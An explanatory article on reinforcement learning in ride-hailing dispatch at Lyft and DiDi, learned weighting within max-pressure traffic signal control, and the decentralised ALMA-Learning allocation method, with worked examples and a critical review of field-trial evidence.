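A platform that sends the nearest free driver to each rider as requests arrive can waste a lot of time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), an account of Lyft's system, gives an example. Driver A is 3 minutes from the first rider and driver B is 2 minutes away, so B gets the trip. A moment later a second rider appears, 5 minutes from B and 10 from A. The pickups now take 12 minutes in total, whereas the opposite assignment would have taken 8. Platforms therefore collect requests for a few seconds and match them as a batch. Each possible pair of driver and rider has a weight, and a solver such as the Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total weight.

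If the weight is simply minus the pickup distance, the solver ignores where each trip leaves the driver. A driver who ends up in a busy centre soon finds another fare, while one in a quiet suburb may have to wait. The learned part fills this gap with a value V(s), the amount that a driver who is free at place and time s can expect to earn from then on. Qin, Tang and colleagues, in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early version that stores these values in a table, with one entry for each hexagonal cell of the map and each time slot of a few minutes. The algorithm goes through the recorded trips of, for example, one month, and after each trip it corrects the entry for the starting point:

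V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ · V(s′) − V(s) ],

where r is the fare, s′ the place and time at which the trip ends, and d its duration. Waiting counts as a trip without a fare.

The expression in square brackets is also the score of a possible match. Without discounting, it is the fare plus V(destination) minus V(origin). Suppose a driver at a place worth 3 can take a fare of 10 to a place worth 2 or a fare of 8 to a place worth 7. The scores are 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 and 8 + 7 − 3 = 12, so the trip with the lower fare is the better choice. If the driver completes that trip and α is 0.1, the value of the starting point rises from 3 to 4.2.

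Subtracting V(origin) matters when there are more drivers than requests. If a second driver, at a place worth 6, could also take the fare of 8, that match would score only 9. The solver therefore sends the first driver and leaves the second where the prospects are better. When every driver gets a request, the origin values add up to the same total in every matching and so have no effect, as Qin and colleagues point out. If every request also gets a driver, the same is true of the fares and destination values, and the choice of matching depends only on differences such as pickup time.

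Later versions changed how the values are learned. *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network that also takes current supply and demand as input. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) went back to a table, with one value per location. Its system matches drivers every two seconds and updates the table every ten.

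Lyft's system also learns in live operation. When drivers were scarce in Miami around New Year's Eve, the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's, then came back down. In the traffic signal tests by Nguyen and colleagues, learning during operation often made results worse. It is less risky in Lyft's system because a bad update changes only the weights, and the solver still returns a valid matching.

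However, live updates do not always work better than historical data. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared their method with a network trained on past trips in simulations of three cities. Their method raised driver income more in two cities (4.3% against 2.9%, and 4.2% against 3.1%) but slightly less in the third (1.4% against 1.5%).

### Field trials

The companies switched the whole city back and forth between the old and the new matching algorithm, because two algorithms running side by side would compete for the same drivers. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent trial, run at DiDi, which tested a model that also replaces the solver.

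| Trial | Compared with | Design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi, neural network values (Qin and colleagues) | Matching by pickup distance | Several cities, switching every 3 hours | Driver income, response rate and fulfilment rate +0.5% to +2% |
| Lyft, 2021 (Azagirre and colleagues) | Lyft's existing matcher | All Lyft's cities, about a month | Requests with no available driver −13%, rider cancellations −3% |
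| DiDi, table updated live (Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues) | DiDi's standard short-sighted matcher | 5 cities, 2 weeks, switching every 3 hours | Driver income +1.3%, completion rate +0.4% |
| DiDi, solver replaced (Liu and colleagues) | DiDi's current system with a solver | 3 cities, 2 weeks, switching every hour | Completion ratio +3.9%, transaction value +3.0% |

Lyft compared its new system with a strong baseline, a matcher it had refined for years. Azagirre and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year, but they rely on the company's internal models for this figure and give no margins of error for any of the results. In all four trials, a company tested its own system.

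Results in the 2022 DiDi trial varied widely between cities. Driver income rose by 2.0% and 1.3% in the two largest cities and by 0.3% and 0.1% in two others, but fell by 0.7% in the fifth. The published average weights each city by its number of calls. Weighting the cities equally gives a 0.6% rise in income and a 0.1% fall in the completion rate. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that drivers and riders are so sparse in small cities that short-sighted matching already works well there.

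The same study shows that a simulator can greatly overstate real gains. In the largest city, the gain in completion rate was 3.6% in simulation but 0.3% in live use. Part of the difference may be because the live version lacked one component and had to follow business rules tuned for the old matcher.

Alternating between the old and new matchers in the same city probably makes the gains look smaller than they are. The new matcher can move drivers to better places only by giving them trips that end there, and at Lyft most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. If a city switches every three hours, much of each interval passes before the full effect appears, and the old matcher then starts with well-placed drivers. Lyft discarded the data around each switch for this reason. After DiDi permanently introduced its 2022 method in one city, a comparison with other cities estimated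 the improvement at 5.3%. However, the comparison covered a short period, and the improvement was in a combined measure whose formula was not disclosed.

### Replacing the solver

Liu and colleagues tested a model that builds a matching one pair at a time. After each choice, it rules out all other pairs with that driver or rider, so the result is always valid. The model is trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, using past matches that led to completed trips as examples to imitate, along with records of which drivers accepted and who cancelled.

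A second version in the same trial kept the solver and replaced only the predictions of acceptance and cancellation. It raised the completion ratio by 1.9%, half the gain of the full model, and shortened the average pickup time by 4.9%, compared with 1.8% for the full model. Also replacing the solver therefore increased completed trips but saved less pickup time.

Liu and colleagues also tested two MARL methods offline, CoRide and CoopRide, which coordinate drivers or regions. Both did worse than DiDi's current system in all three test cities, with completion ratios 0.7% to 2.5% lower. The 2022 method was also worse, by 0.5% to 0.7%. These tests may understate the benefit of far-sighted methods, because the simulator replays recorded driver states and so may not fully capture the gains from moving drivers to better places. The current system may also include an estimate of future value, since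 Liu and colleagues list one among the signals that must inform dispatch decisions.

### Are these trials evidence for MARL?

Qin and colleagues model each driver as an independent agent, but drivers do not choose their trips because the system imposes their actions. All drivers share one value function, and the algorithm never computes a policy for a single driver. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* likewise describes the 2022 system as using learning only for the values. DiDi also tried large-scale multi-agent learning, but Qin and colleagues report promising results only in a simplified environment.

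The trials support the narrower claim that learned estimates of delayed effects can improve a good short-sighted optimiser in live operation. They do not test whether agents can coordinate or manage with only local information. The solver prevents two drivers from going to the same rider, a conflict that MARL agents would have to learn to avoid.

The solver does not prevent conflicts over future trips. Suppose there are two free drivers and three requests. Two requests pay 8 each and end at a station, and the third pays 10 and ends in a suburb where a driver will earn another 2. The first driver to reach the station will earn another 7 there, but a second will find no riders. If the station's value in the table is 7, the solver chooses both station trips, for a predicted total of 30. The drivers actually earn 8 + 8 + 7 = 23, although one trip to each place would have earned them 27.

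Experience then lowers the station's value towards 3.5, the average each driver earns when two go there. Once the value falls below 4, the solver sends one driver to the suburb. The other earns 7 at the station, so the station's value rises again. It eventually hovers around 4 as the solver switches between the two plans. This is another form of the non-stationarity in MARL, because the value of a place depends on how many other drivers the system sends there. Tang and colleagues similarly note that the training target changes as soon as a new value network goes into use.

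The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching for the scores it receives, so its guarantee is also weaker when those scores are estimates. If each score can be wrong by up to e, a matching of n pairs can fall short of the true optimum by up to 2ne, because the scores may overstate the value of the chosen matching by ne and understate that of the best matching by as much. With 100 pairs, scores of about 10 and errors of up to 0.5, the loss could reach 100 out of a total of about 1,000. This bound also assumes that a matching's true value is the sum of its pairs' true scores, which is not the case in the station example.

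Central matching also requires the position of every driver and the details of every request. A ride-hailing company already has these data, so it would gain little from decentralised decisions. Traffic signals in a city, or devices with different owners, may have no central system that collects the equivalent data.

### Learning inside max-pressure control

Max-pressure is a local control method, and engineers have combined it with learning in several ways. One approach, used in MPLight, lets the learner choose the signal phases and bases its reward on pressure. Another guides the learner with a reference policy from a traffic model. In both cases the learner still controls the lights, so the stability theorem for max-pressure does not apply. For example, a learner with a pressure-based reward can pick a phase that max-pressure would never choose.

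A third way is to keep the max-pressure rule and let the learner tune part of it. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) does this by combining two versions of the rule. One measures pressure by queues, using detectors in the road, and the other uses travel times from connected vehicles, which report their own movements. Detectors can fail and connected vehicles may be rare, so which version works better varies by place and time. At each decision, a policy shared by all junctions weights the two versions based on local traffic and sensor conditions. The phase with the highest combined pressure then gets green.

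Suppose the combined pressure is a weighted average of the two.

| | Queue pressure | Travel-time pressure | Combined, queue weight 0.8 | Combined, queue weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| East–west | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

The learner's weights determine which phase gets green here because the two versions rank different phases first. If both ranked the same phase first, no weights could change the outcome.

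Zhu and Tan prove that the combined controller keeps the long-run average queue finite however the learner sets the weights, provided the learner does not use information about the future. The guarantee therefore holds even if the policy is badly trained or picks the weights at random. Unlike the original theorem, it allows for roads that fill up and block the junction behind them. The model does not limit the length of the queues outside the network, where cars wait when they cannot enter.

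The proof still depends on several conditions:

- Average demand is steady, and some permitted way of running the signals could serve it with capacity to spare.
- The share of cars making each turn is known at each decision and stays fixed until the next.
- No phase stays red beyond a set maximum time.
- Each version of the rule in the mix meets the theorem's requirements, which Zhu and Tan verify for the two they use.

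An incident that removes too much capacity violates the first condition. Like the original theorem, this one does not cover delay, so poorly chosen weights can still make drivers wait longer.

In simulations of 45 junctions in the Chinese city of Qinzhou, the learned mix reduced average delay by 15.6% compared with the queue version and by 8.6% compared with the travel-time version. It also beat the best fixed mix by about 7%. That fixed mix was less than 2% better than the travel-time version, so most of the learned mix's gain over the travel-time version came from adapting the weights. When Zhu and Tan moved the policy to another network without retraining, average delay was only 2.4% higher than under a policy trained on that network.

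### Learning how contested a resource is

*Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings, 2021) introduces ALMA-Learning, which has no central matcher. It targets repeated assignment problems in which each agent needs one resource, such as a parking space, and agents cannot message one another. Each agent has access to its own value for each resource, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can detect whether a resource is free and whether its own attempt has collided with another agent's.

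The method builds on ALMA, a heuristic without learning. Each agent first tries to take its favourite resource. If several agents try to take the same one, each backs off with a probability of roughly 1 minus its loss, the difference in value between that resource and its next choice. Agents with good alternatives are therefore more likely to give way. An agent that backs off checks the other resources in order of preference and tries to take one that is free.

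This rule fails when an attractive alternative is already taken. In an example from Danassis and colleagues, three agents value three resources as follows.

| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 3 collide on resource 1. Agent 3 expects to lose only 0.1 by giving way, so it backs off with 90% probability, compared with 50% for agent 1. But agent 2 already has resource 2, so agent 3 ends up with resource 3, which is worth nothing to it. The total value is then 2, whereas it would have been 2.5 if agent 1 had taken resource 3 instead.

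ALMA-Learning replaces the assumed loss with one learned from experience. When an agent starts with one resource and ends up with a worse one, it updates

loss ← (1 − α) · loss + α · (value of the first resource − value of the one it got).

With α = 0.1, one such defeat raises agent 3's loss from 0.1 to 0.19, and ten raise it to about 0.69. After ten defeats, its probability of backing off has fallen from 90% to 31%, so agent 1 gives way more often. Each agent also records the average value it obtains after starting with each resource. If it keeps losing the contest for its favourite resource, it starts with a different one.

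Danassis and colleagues prove that the agents eventually stop changing their starting resource. The allocation can still change, because two agents may keep competing for the same resource and take turns winning it. This makes the outcome fairer over time, but they do not prove that it is efficient.

The evidence for efficiency comes from experiments with up to 1,024 agents, in which the Hungarian algorithm computed the optimum. The table shows the percentage by which the total value fell short of this optimum across problem sizes. The greedy method goes through the agents in random order and gives each its favourite remaining resource.

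| Preferences | Greedy | ALMA | ALMA-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby resources are worth more | 1.5–18.7 | 0–9.6 | 0–0.9 |
| All agents have similar preferences | 8.1–12.9 | 3.0–10.6 | 1.3–2.3 |
| Each resource is worth 0 or 1 | 0.1–14.7 | 0–16.9 | 0–0.4 |

In most cases, 32 to 512 rounds of training were enough. The researchers also used the method to schedule meetings, with one agent per meeting and time slots as the resources. With 20 to 100 participants and up to 100 meetings, the result was at most 4.8% worse than a commercial constraint solver's with a 20-minute limit. With 280 meetings, the result was at most 8.8% below an upper bound on the optimum.

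These results bear more directly on the case for MARL than the ride-hailing trials do, because the agents both learn and act on their own. They are also compared with a strict benchmark, which many MARL studies lack. But the Hungarian algorithm needs only about a billion steps for 1,024 agents, which a computer can do in seconds, so at this size the method is useful only where nobody can collect the agents' preferences. The method also requires agents to know their own values and face the same contest many times. And every agent must follow the rule, because an owner could program an agent never to back off, and it would win every contest against agents that do.
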